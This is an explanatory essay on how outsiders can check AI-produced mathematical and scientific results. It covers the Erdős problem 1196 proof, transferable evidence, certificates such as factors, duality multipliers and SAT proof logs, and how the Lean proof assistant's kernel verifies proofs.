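# How outsiders can check scientific and engineering results produced by AI

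## Why one user's confidence is not enough for everyone else

AI systems now produce results that people once had to find for themselves, such as proofs of open conjectures, analyses of data, and hypotheses for a laboratory to test. The user is the person or company that runs the system and gets the result. An outsider is anyone who took no part in producing the result but whom the user asks to rely on it. Long before AI, scientists had to decide when to accept a measurement from someone else's laboratory, and mathematicians had to decide what to do with proofs too long for any one person to read. With AI, there are more results to judge, and some users cannot explain the results they present.

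### One proof, three people

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave a problem to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro and got back what looked to him like a correct proof. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he used a single prompt and did not know the problem's history. The problem was number 1196 on a website that collects the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and several prominent mathematicians had failed to solve it.

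The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. Each member $a$ has the weight $1/(a \log a)$. In 1966, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least $x$, the weights add up to at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as $x$ grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had proved the best known bound, about 1.399, but had got stuck trying to lower it to 1.

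Price could not judge the argument himself, but he had watched the system produce the answer and had some experience of its answers to similar problems. He and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, also routinely feed proposed solutions back to ChatGPT and have it look for errors until it reports none, as Castelvecchi (2026) describes in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* This check has some value, but Castelvecchi adds that language models used this way miss many errors and report some that don't exist.

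Lichtman thought the raw output was "quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift it to work out what it meant, but he could follow its argument without knowing anything about Price or the model. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose eight authors include Price and Lichtman, sets out the cleaned-up version. Its central idea is to use a random chain of numbers in which each divides the next. A primitive set, in which no number divides another, can contain at most one number from such a chain. So the probabilities that the chain hits each member of the set add up to at most 1. If the chain passes through each number $n$ with probability at least $1/(n \log n)$ divided by some constant $M$, the weights $1/(n \log n)$ of the set's members add up to at most $M$. The remaining work is to build a chain for which $M$ is close to 1.

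The model's output suggested a rule for building one, which divides $n$ by a prime power $q$ with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$, where $\Lambda(q)$ is $\log p$ if $q$ is a power of the prime $p$. The probabilities must add up to 1, and anyone with a calculator can confirm that they do for $n = 12$, where the rule divides by 2 with probability 0.279, by 4 with probability 0.279 and by 3 with probability 0.442.

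The third person read about the result in a magazine and cannot follow the proof. This reader has the reporter's word that Lichtman and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, found the argument sound. Castelvecchi also reports that Barreto had the proof certified in Lean, a proof assistant. People write statements and proofs as code in this software, and it checks every step. Both reports are good reasons to believe the result, but neither gives the reader any part of the proof.

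This case is slightly odd because the user had weaker grounds for confidence than the specialist. In a laboratory, the person who ran the experiment usually knows most about whether it worked.

### Transferable evidence

Lichtman had transferable evidence, which the magazine reader lacked. Evidence is transferable if a competent outsider can examine it and be convinced without trusting the user. The term adapts an idea from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion "just by consideration of each of the steps in the proof" (*Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, 2009). How the author found the steps should not matter.

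Easwaran wanted to explain a puzzle that another philosopher, Don Fallis, had raised. Mathematicians accept some proofs that very probably contain mistakes. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to about 10,000 pages across hundreds of publications, and no single person has followed all of it. Yet mathematicians reject "probabilistic proofs" whose chance of error is far smaller, which seems backwards if they want certainty.

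The standard example is the Miller–Rabin test for whether a number $n$ is prime. Each round of the test is a quick calculation using $n$ and a smaller number. If $n$ is prime, it passes with every smaller number, so a single failure proves that $n$ is composite. If $n$ is composite, it fails with at least three quarters of the smaller numbers, so the chance that it passes with $k$ of them picked at random is at most $1/4^k$. For fifteen numbers, that is already less than one in a billion. By Bayes' theorem, $k$ passes multiply the mathematician's initial odds against $n$ being prime by at most $1/4^k$, so if $n$ keeps passing, she can become as sure as she likes that it is prime by testing more numbers.

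If she publishes her list of numbers and every calculation, a reader can confirm that none of the numbers showed $n$ to be composite, but still has no reason to be convinced that $n$ is prime. As many as a quarter of the numbers below a composite $n$ may fail to show that it is composite, so someone who wanted to pass $n$ off as prime could often find a hundred of them and publish those. The reader couldn't tell that list from an honest one. Her result is evidence because she chose the numbers independently of $n$, but only she was there when she chose them. Agreeing on a public list in advance, such as successive digits of π, doesn't help either, because an author with some freedom over which $n$ to use can look for a composite one that passes the test with every number on the list.

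Easwaran's answer to the puzzle is that transferability benefits a community but does nothing for a mathematician working alone. If every published argument is transferable, nobody needs special authority, and people can find old mistakes when standards of rigour rise. He offers this mainly as a description of what mathematicians do and leaves open whether they are right to insist on transferability. Fallis concedes in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that his earlier work had considered only the goals of individuals.

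The obvious objection is that the reader can run the test again. Jackson (2009) makes this objection in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, pointing out that readers of ordinary proofs also do some of the work themselves, and not all in the same way. Told that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply and another will compare decimals. If that counts as transfer, he argues, it should also count when a reader picks her own random numbers and repeats the test until she is satisfied. Easwaran had anticipated this objection. He replies that the rerun has different steps from the original, so the reader receives a piece of evidence and not the author's argument.

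For an outsider facing an AI-made result, Jackson seems to have the stronger argument. His reader ends up convinced without trusting anybody, which is all that transferable evidence in the broad sense requires. But her conviction comes entirely from a fresh test, which is practical because Miller–Rabin is fast, and the author's own run adds nothing to it. Easwaran similarly argues that a published experiment is not transferable, since the reader must take the author's word that it happened as described, but is useful because others can try to repeat it. Some experiments are hard to repeat, though, because they destroy their sample or need the Large Hadron Collider.

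### Trusting people who have checked

When a test is expensive, most people, including most scientists, never run it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this is normal and rational. In his account, if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim, B can be justified in believing it too, even if B can't follow A's reasons or understand the claim.

Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors on how often a beam of photons produces a certain short-lived particle. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment. Groups in five places then divided up the analysis, measuring 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously",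 without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the community and to no one in it, and he leaves the choice to the reader.

Transferable evidence still matters even though physicists rely on trust, because Hardwig's account attaches two conditions to that trust. First, B's reasons for trusting A are evidence about A, not about the claim, so B's belief adds nothing to the case for the claim. A chain of such appeals therefore has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Second, a layman may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer. This matters less among peers, because they can test the argument and a biased colleague "will be found out". A company announcing what its own model has achieved plainly has a stake, so its word is a weak place for the chain to end.

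The two philosophers' views are fairly compatible. Most people will always depend on trust, and that trust is sound when a competent person who was free to disagree has examined evidence that did not depend on the user's word. The magazine reader's belief about problem 1196 is well founded because Lichtman's belief was well founded.

### Four questions in one

People who ask whether an AI-made result is "verified" may be asking any of four things, and different evidence answers each.

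- Is the claim true? Depending on the field, the answer comes from a certificate (data supplied with the result that lets a simple procedure confirm it), a machine-checked proof, an engineering test, a rerun of the analysis or an independent replication.
- Is it the claim that the user announced? Somebody who knows the subject has to compare the announcement with the exact statement proved or the exact quantity measured.
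- Did the user produce it as described? Only records can show this: the model, the prompts, the logs, the number of attempts.
- Is it new? That takes a search of the literature, preferably by specialists.

A machine-checked proof is very strong evidence on the first question but no evidence on the second. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker. *FaithSieve* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating proofs, warns that a successful Lean proof is useful only when its statement faithfully represents the original one. A mathematician can easily compare the two statements for problem 1196. The conjecture was that the excess over 1 shrinks to zero, and the theorem is the stronger result that it shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $\log x$. Lean would also have accepted a correct proof of a theorem weaker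 than the conjecture.

Another Erdős problem, number 728, shows that answering the first question can leave the third open. An AI system called Aristotle had produced a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that some people believed, mistakenly, that one of the AI outputs had built on a human's mathematical observation, in which case the AI would not have solved the problem on its own. The proof couldn't settle that, since it would have been equally valid either way. Tao vouched for the AI's autonomy, which helped to settle opinion, so people still relied on someone's word for how the proof was produced, though not for whether it was correct. The claim that Price used one prompt likewise rests largely on Price's word.

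*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open and human experts evaluated its findings. The experts classed thirteen conjectures as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, but a solution to each of the other eight conjectures was already in the literature. Presenting those eight answers as new discoveries would be misleading even if they were correct. Novelty also can't be established conclusively, because a search can miss earlier work. A practised searcher found no earlier solution to problem 728, but according to the write-up, one may exist.

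None of the four covers whether the result is worth having, though an outsider can rely on a theorem without finding it interesting. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) argues that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. Problem 1196 partly supports this view, since much of its interest came later, when specialists used the method to settle another 1966 conjecture and shorten the proof of a third.

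### What AI changes

All of this applied to human results too, but AI has changed the effort involved. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of producing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter. A paper took expertise and months of work, so its existence was some evidence that its author was serious. AI removes much of that work without making papers correspondingly easier to check. Everyone who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the checking, and the system works only while the community can keep up with the total, which grows with both the number of papers and the effort each one takes to check. In October 2025 the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write.

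Ma doubts that better AI will be enough to close the gap between generating results and checking them, partly because careless users can keep using worse systems as long as plausible work is rewarded. This doubt looks too strong for mathematics. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than a decade and finished in 2014; *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions two results from 2026 that took hours to days. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) starts from the prospect of nearly effortless proof checking and argues that human judgment will be scarce instead. Easier proof checking helps with the first of the four questions but leaves the other three about as hard to answer as before. Outside mathematics, even the first remains hard. Cory-Wright notes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory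 experiments and clinical trials cannot easily speed up to match the supply of hypotheses.

AI also changes, less visibly, what a referee can take for granted. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, collects evidence that referees of mathematics papers mostly do not check every line. They compare the outline with what they know and read the surprising parts closely. This works tolerably if the author has already worked through the routine parts. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) imagines two identical papers, one written without AI and the other wholly generated by it. The two should be equally convincing to a reader who checks every line, as Easwaran's account implies. But a referee who checks only some parts has less reason to trust the generated paper, because possibly nobody has worked through the rest of it, whereas the paper written without AI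 comes with a presumption that somebody has.

Mathematicians' rule is that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies that drew on more than 600 survey replies, states this rule. Authors also give talks and answer questions about their work. A user can now publish an argument without being able to do any of this. The reader then trusts the user, who trusts the model, and Hardwig's chain no longer ends with a person who understands the argument and has verified it.

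This did not happen with Problem 1196 because Barreto saw that Price had sent him something unusual and told people who could judge it. Eight people have since signed a proof they can vouch for. A correct proof that nobody noticed would have stayed on the website unread, and most visitors would have struggled to tell it from a wrong one.

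## Results that come with a short check anyone can run

Some results, unlike the proof of problem 1196, come with data that let almost anyone check whether they are right. Suppose a user claims that 8,633 is not prime. An outsider might have to try all 24 primes up to 89 before finding one that divides it. If the user adds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the outsider only has to multiply the two numbers. The two factors are a certificate for the claim, and checking them takes far less work than finding them.

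Unlike a list of passed Miller–Rabin rounds, these factors prove the claim no matter how the user found them, even if it was by a lucky guess or after ten thousand failed attempts.

### Programs that certify their answers

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that software for complicated problems should always return answers that are easy to check. An ordinary program takes an input $x$ and returns an answer $y$, and the person running it usually can't tell whether a bug has made $y$ wrong. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate $w$. A separate, much simpler program called the checker takes $x$, $y$ and $w$ and accepts or rejects the answer. Anyone who relies on an accepted answer has to trust the checker, but not the program that found the answer.

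The first example is deciding whether the points in a network, which are joined by links, can each be coloured red or green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no. A certifying program also outputs the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of links, such as a triangle, if the answer is no. Colours must alternate around a loop, so the starting point of an odd loop would need both colours. An outsider can check a "no" by confirming that the network contains the loop, without knowing the theorem that every network without such a colouring has an odd loop.

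McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checker isn't enough, and that people must also be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer. They also point out that when a checker rejects a result, the answer may still be right and only the certificate wrong. They know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. Two of the colleagues, Mehlhorn and Näher, came to the idea after finding a bug in the part of their software library that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossing links.

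They were writing about conventional software, which could at least conceivably be proved correct. The case for certificates seems stronger with a language model, since nobody can prove that its answers will be correct. A certificate lets an outsider check the one answer they need without such a proof.

### The factors of RSA-896

From 1991 on, the company RSA Security published large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes for factoring them. RSA encryption depends on such numbers being hard to factor. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored one of them, RSA-896, which is 896 bits (270 decimal digits) long. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) consists almost entirely of the number and its two 135-digit factors.

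Anyone can multiply the factors instantly in a programming language that handles large whole numbers. A pocket calculator can do part of the check. The factors end in 557,919 and 513,489, whose product is 286,485,269,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 269,391. This confirms only six of the 270 digits, so it would catch most typing errors near the end but doesn't replace the full multiplication. A reader who also wants to check that both factors are prime can run the Miller–Rabin test on them.

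A reader can't learn from the multiplication how Weis found the factors or how much computing it took. Weis credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the digits would be the same if a person had done all the work or if somebody had leaked the secret primes. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, adds that the GPUs were otherwise idle. An outsider has to rely on Weis's account or on records of the run for all of this.

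Anyone could check the previous record without knowing how it was achieved. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted 130 digits followed by the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained that a single division confirmed the claim. Lu said little about his method beyond a remark about "good old paper and pencil". The reporter cited another Cognition engineer, who said the work may have taken at least seven months. The reporter also supposed that Lu had used no AI and had tried random primes until one worked. Lu can't have found the factor that way, because there are about $3 \times 10^{127}$ primes with 130 digits. kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents instead.

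The factors of RSA-896 don't show what else the method used to find them could break. RSA encryption in practice uses numbers of about 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that factoring a number that size with the standard method would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896.

### Proving that nothing does better

A certificate can show that something exists, as a factor does. For a large class of problems, a certificate can also show that no better solution exists, so an outsider can check a computer's result when it is meant to be the best plan or the cheapest design.

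Take a workshop that earns 3 for each table and 2 for each chair. It can make at most four pieces a day, of which at most two can be tables. If it makes $x$ tables and $y$ chairs, and fractions are allowed, the problem is to maximize $3x + 2y$ subject to

$$x + y \le 4, \qquad x \le 2, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

Two tables and two chairs satisfy all four conditions and earn 10. To show that no plan earns more, double the first inequality and add the second:

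$$2(x + y) + x \;\le\; 2 \cdot 4 + 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 3x + 2y \le 10.$$

Every permitted plan obeys both inequalities, so none earns more than 10. The certificate is the plan (2, 2) and the multipliers 2 and 1. An outsider can check it by hand, whatever program produced it.

The multipliers come from a second problem that mirrors the first. Multiplying the first inequality by some $u \ge 0$ and the second by some $v \ge 0$, then adding them, gives $(u + v)x + uy \le 4u + 2v$. Because $x$ and $y$ aren't negative, the left side is at least $3x + 2y$ whenever $u + v$ is at least 3 and $u$ is at least 2, so the right side is a cap on earnings. Choosing $u = 3$ and $v = 0$ gives a cap of 12, which is true but too loose to be useful. The smallest cap is 10, from $u = 2$ and $v = 1$.

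The two answers are both 10 because of a theorem called strong duality. If a problem of this kind, called a linear program, has a best value, some set of multipliers gives a cap exactly equal to it. So the same kind of certificate exists for a problem with a million constraints, though checking it then takes a computer. Primal-dual algorithms build the plan and the cap together, and McConnell and colleagues note that all such algorithms in combinatorial optimization are certifying.

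The guarantee fails if the quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a scheduler wants to accept as many of three jobs as possible, but any two of them clash, so it can accept only one. Accepting half of each job satisfies every inequality of the form "these two add up to at most 1" and gives a total of 1.5, so no multipliers can prove a cap below 1.5. Here an outsider can round the cap down to 1, because the number of jobs must be whole. With ten separate trios, the cap is 15 and the true best is 10, so rounding helps only if it is done for each trio separately. In harder problems the clashes overlap, and the only known proof may be a long search through cases.

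### A matrix scheme checkable by expansion

The workshop certificate is easy to check because the check is only algebra. The same is true of one of the better-known AI discoveries of 2025, a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids of numbers) using fewer multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that writes and improves programs, found a scheme that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

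A much older trick shows what such a scheme looks like. The product of two complex numbers $a + bi$ and $c + di$ is $(ac - bd) + (ad + bc)i$, which seems to need four multiplications. Three are enough:

$$P = ac, \qquad Q = bd, \qquad R = (a + b)(c + d).$$

The real part is $P - Q$, and the imaginary part is $R - P - Q$. Expanding $R$ gives $ac + ad + bc + bd$, and subtracting $P = ac$ and $Q = bd$ leaves $ad + bc$, which confirms the second formula.

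AlphaEvolve's scheme has the same form with more terms. Each of its 48 products is a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each of the answer's 16 entries is a weighted sum of those products. There are 256 ways to pair an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other, so expanding the products gives 256 coefficients for each of the 16 entries, or 4,096 in all. The scheme is correct if the right 64 of these equal 1 and the rest equal 0. A laptop can check that almost instantly. The expansion has to keep each pair in order, because in practice the entries are often smaller matrices, for which $AB$ and $BA$ can differ.

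Other people can build on the scheme without access to AlphaEvolve, because the scheme is the whole discovery. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a scheme that uses 48 multiplications and no complex numbers. It also uses ordinary fractions to rewrite another AlphaEvolve scheme, which multiplies a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 matrix in 63 multiplications.

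Expansion confirms only the number of multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) describes a version that also needs 204 additions, subtractions and scalings. Its conclusion does not claim that this is optimal or that anyone has measured a faster running time. A scheme with fewer multiplications can easily be slower on a real machine, because additions and moving data also take time. The 48 products also don't show whether 47 would be enough.

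### Logging a search that found nothing

Sometimes the claim is that no solution exists, but there is no odd loop or pair of multipliers to prove it. In the 1990s or earlier, the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer to one such problem, which asks whether the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$). Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they can't. Such a division exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

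They used a SAT solver, not a language model. A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy them all. Each number has a variable that records which part it goes in. Each triple adds two conditions, that its members are not all in the first part and that they are not all in the second. For the numbers up to 7,825, this makes 18,944 conditions on 6,494 variables.

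For 7,824, the certificate is the division, which a computer can check in a second. For 7,825, the solver's report alone that it found no division would be weak evidence, because a solver with a bug might also find none. The solver therefore has to write a log of its reasoning that a checker can confirm line by line.

The triangle from the colouring problem, with its points labelled A, B and C, is small enough to show how this works. The log needs two lines.

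1. A is red. To check this, the checker supposes that A is green. The link from A to B then forces B to be red, and the link from A to C forces C to be red, but B and C are linked and can't both be red. So A can't be green.
2. Contradiction. With A red, B and C must both be green, and the link between them forbids that too.

To check each line, the checker assumes the opposite and follows the forced consequences until they conflict, so it never has to search. Once it accepts a line, it can use that line to check later ones. If the last line is a contradiction, the original conditions have no solution.

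The DRAT format, which Heule and colleagues used, also allows lines that rule out some solutions, as long as they can't rule out all of them. For example, the two parts are interchangeable, so the solver can add a line that puts 2,520 in the first part. If a valid division has 2,520 in the second part, swapping the parts gives a valid division with it in the first. These lines must also pass a mechanical test. The solver can also delete conditions it no longer needs, which is safe because removing a condition never makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

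The researchers split the problem into a million cases to spread the work over 800 processor cores. Each case fixes the places of 12 to 49 numbers. They logged a refutation of every case and a separate proof that the cases cover every possibility. The search took about two days, or 35,000 hours of processor time. It would have taken about 300,000 hours with their first settings, but they reduced this by adjusting some constants by hand. They didn't need to justify the constants, because bad ones could only have slowed the search.

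The log took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that lists the cases. Anyone can use this file to regenerate the log in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in about 16,000 more. This certificate lets outsiders check the result without trusting the solver, but doing so takes almost as much computing as the original search.

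Checking a random sample of the cases can't establish that no solution exists, because a single exception makes that claim false. Of the million cases for 7,824, exactly one had a solution. Somebody who checked a thousand cases at random would have had a 99.9% chance of missing it and wrongly concluding that no division of 7,824 exists. Sampling can still catch a solver that is often wrong.

Even a complete check requires trusting two small things, the program that turned the question about triples into conditions and the checker itself. The program is 19 lines of code that a programmer can read. For the checker, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports rebuilding the log and running it through a checker that has been formally proved correct. This took 2,608 processor days, nearly four times as long as the first check, and still relied on the 19 lines or something equivalent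 being right.

Nobody can read the proof. Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this sort as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They did extract one intelligible piece. In every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. But

$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 625^2 + 7800^2 = 7825^2,$$

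so 7,825 can't join either part. This explains the last step nicely. Why those four numbers must be where they are is a question that only the mass of cases answers, and Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

### Claims that have no certificate

The obvious certificate for a claim that something exists is the thing itself. Certificates for claims that nothing better exists are less predictable. The workshop example needed two multipliers and the triples proof 200 terabytes, and for many such claims no one has found a certificate. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can be made to certify its answers, in a weak sense and without becoming much slower, but only if there is already a formal proof that the program is correct. They admit the construction is artificial. For a mathematical claim about all cases, the usual substitute is a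 full proof, which a proof assistant can check if somebody writes it in a form the assistant accepts.

Randomized methods are a further exception. Mehlhorn states in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* that Monte Carlo algorithms, which make random choices and have a small chance of error, have no certifying counterpart. The Miller–Rabin primality test is a Monte Carlo algorithm, and passing its rounds does not prove that a number is prime.

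A certificate also applies only to the problem as written. If the workshop can really make five pieces a day, it can earn 12 from two tables and three chairs, so the proof that 10 is the maximum is valid but solves the wrong problem. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should deliver a machine-checkable proof with each answer, and they try this on tax calculations, among other things. The proof can confirm that the tax due follows from the declared income under the published rules. Avni and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme doesn't check whether the declaration is honest or whether the rules were written down correctly.

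A claim about causes can be impossible to check from the data alone. Suppose an AI system analyses hospital records and concludes that a drug shortens stays. The records show how long the patients who took it stayed, but not how long the same patients would have stayed without it. If doctors gave the drug mainly to people who were less ill, a useless drug could produce exactly the same records. An outsider can't tell these two possibilities apart by any calculation on the records, and has to find out from the hospital how the doctors chose the patients.

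Nothing the user could supply today would confirm a forecast. Even waiting may not settle it, since a bridge that survives the winter is consistent with both a 70% and a 95% forecast chance of survival. If a system has made hundreds of forecasts, outsiders can check whether about 70% of the events it gave a 70% chance happened. This is useful evidence of how reliable the system has been, but its next forecast could still be bad.

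## How proof assistants let mathematicians accept proofs nobody has read

Many theorems have no short certificate, and outsiders who can't follow the proof have usually had to rely on somebody who can. A proof assistant lets them accept a theorem even if nobody has read its proof.

### What Lean checks

Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians use most. Leonardo de Moura, then at Microsoft, introduced it in 2013. The Lean code below defines "even" and then proves, in three lines, that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number.

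```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_two (n : Nat) (h : IsEven n) : IsEven (n + 2) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨k + 1, by omega⟩
```

A number $n$ is even under the definition if $n = 2k$ for some number $k$. The first line of the theorem, up to the sign `:=`, is the formal statement. It means that for any natural number $n$, if $n$ is even (an assumption labelled `h`), then $n + 2$ is even.

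The last two lines are the proof script, a list of instructions for building a proof. The first instruction splits the assumption into a number $k$ and the fact that $n = 2k$. The second gives $k + 1$ as the number whose double is $n + 2$. That leaves the equation $n + 2 = 2(k + 1)$ to be proved by `omega`, a program that finds proofs of simple facts about whole numbers.

Lean runs the script to build a proof object. In Lean, a proof that a number $n$ is even is a pair consisting of a number $k$ and a proof that $n = 2k$. The proof object for this theorem is a function that turns any such pair for $n$ into one for $n + 2$. Given 10 and its pair, which contains 5, the function returns a pair containing 6 and a proof that 12 = 2 × 6.

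The kernel then checks the proof object. Everything in Lean has a type, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The kernel confirms that every function in the object gets inputs of the type it requires, and accepts the theorem only if the type of the whole object matches the formal statement. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) points out that this is type-checking, which compilers have long used to catch mistakes such as dividing a number by a word.

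The kernel checks the proof object that the script produces, not the script itself. If a bug in `omega` produced a bad argument, the resulting object would have the wrong type and the kernel would reject it. So it doesn't matter whether an expert, a beginner or a language model wrote the script. According to Lean's reference manual, two blue ticks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof.

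This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which says that a small independent program should be able to check the proofs a system produces. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who designed one of the first proof assistants in the late 1960s. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, explains that the tactic engine, which runs the script's instructions, proposes a proof, and the kernel accepts or rejects it. A reader who distrusts Lean's own kernel can pass the proof objects to a different checker. One such checker, nanoda, is written in Rust, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents another written in Lean itself.

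Most proofs build on earlier results, and a new Lean proof can use any theorem or definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

The kernel can have bugs, and it doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. But an outsider who accepts the kernel and the statement does not need to read the proof.

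### Why three computer scientists thought it would fail

Mathematicians were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by reducing it to nearly 2,000 configurations, which they checked by computer. No referee could repeat that work by hand, so many mathematicians were uneasy about accepting the proof.

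In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification could never earn people's belief. They were mainly attacking attempts to prove computer programs correct, but they based their argument on how mathematicians come to believe theorems.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) describes a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere, and confidence grows as the result holds up. This process can also expose mistakes, though not always quickly. An American and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group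 went back to reconsider its proof only after a third group's proof supported the American result.

De Millo and colleagues gave several reasons why formal verifications couldn't go through anything similar:

- They are far too long to produce for anything that matters. A programmer who fed a real program to an automatic verifier would always get back "NOT VERIFIED".
- They are too tedious to read, so people can believe them only "blindly, as a pure act of faith".
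- One verification is no use for the next, even if the two programs differ by a single line, so no community could form around them.
- Somebody has to translate an informal requirement into a formal one, and no formal check covers that step.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied the same year that he didn't think the correctness of a theorem should be decided "by a general election". In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he says De Millo and colleagues made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. That seems about right, although some of their four reasons have held up better than others.

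### Two proofs that referees could not fully check

The claim about length was wrong. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. The proof covers the mathematical argument and the program that goes through the configurations, so readers no longer have to trust that program separately. Asperti and colleagues put the formal proofs of this theorem and two other well-known ones at 30,000 to 75,000 lines each.

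De Millo and colleagues imagined proofs written out in full. They quoted an estimate that a proof of one conjecture by the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan would take 2,000 pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis. Nobody has to write all of that out, because a formal proof can use earlier theorems without expanding them, just as an ordinary proof does, as Asperti and colleagues explain.

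The Kepler conjecture also counts against the claim that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on a lot of computation. After three years, reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* believed the proof was correct but said they couldn't check it thoroughly, because so many of its small components had no general idea behind them. The journal published a short version and posted the code and data on its website without reviewing them.

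Mathematicians had tried the process that De Millo and colleagues recommended, giving expert readers plenty of time with the original proof, but the readers were still not certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then settled the matter with a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines.

### A theorem whose author had doubts

Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) contrasts Hales, who wanted to convince the world, with Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself. Scholze, a German mathematician and Fields Medalist, had worked with Dustin Clausen to prove a theorem about "liquid vector spaces" that was meant to support a new foundation for parts of analysis. He still had doubts about the written proof, and as far as he knew, nobody else had gone through the details. In December 2020 he publicly challenged users of proof assistants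 to check it.

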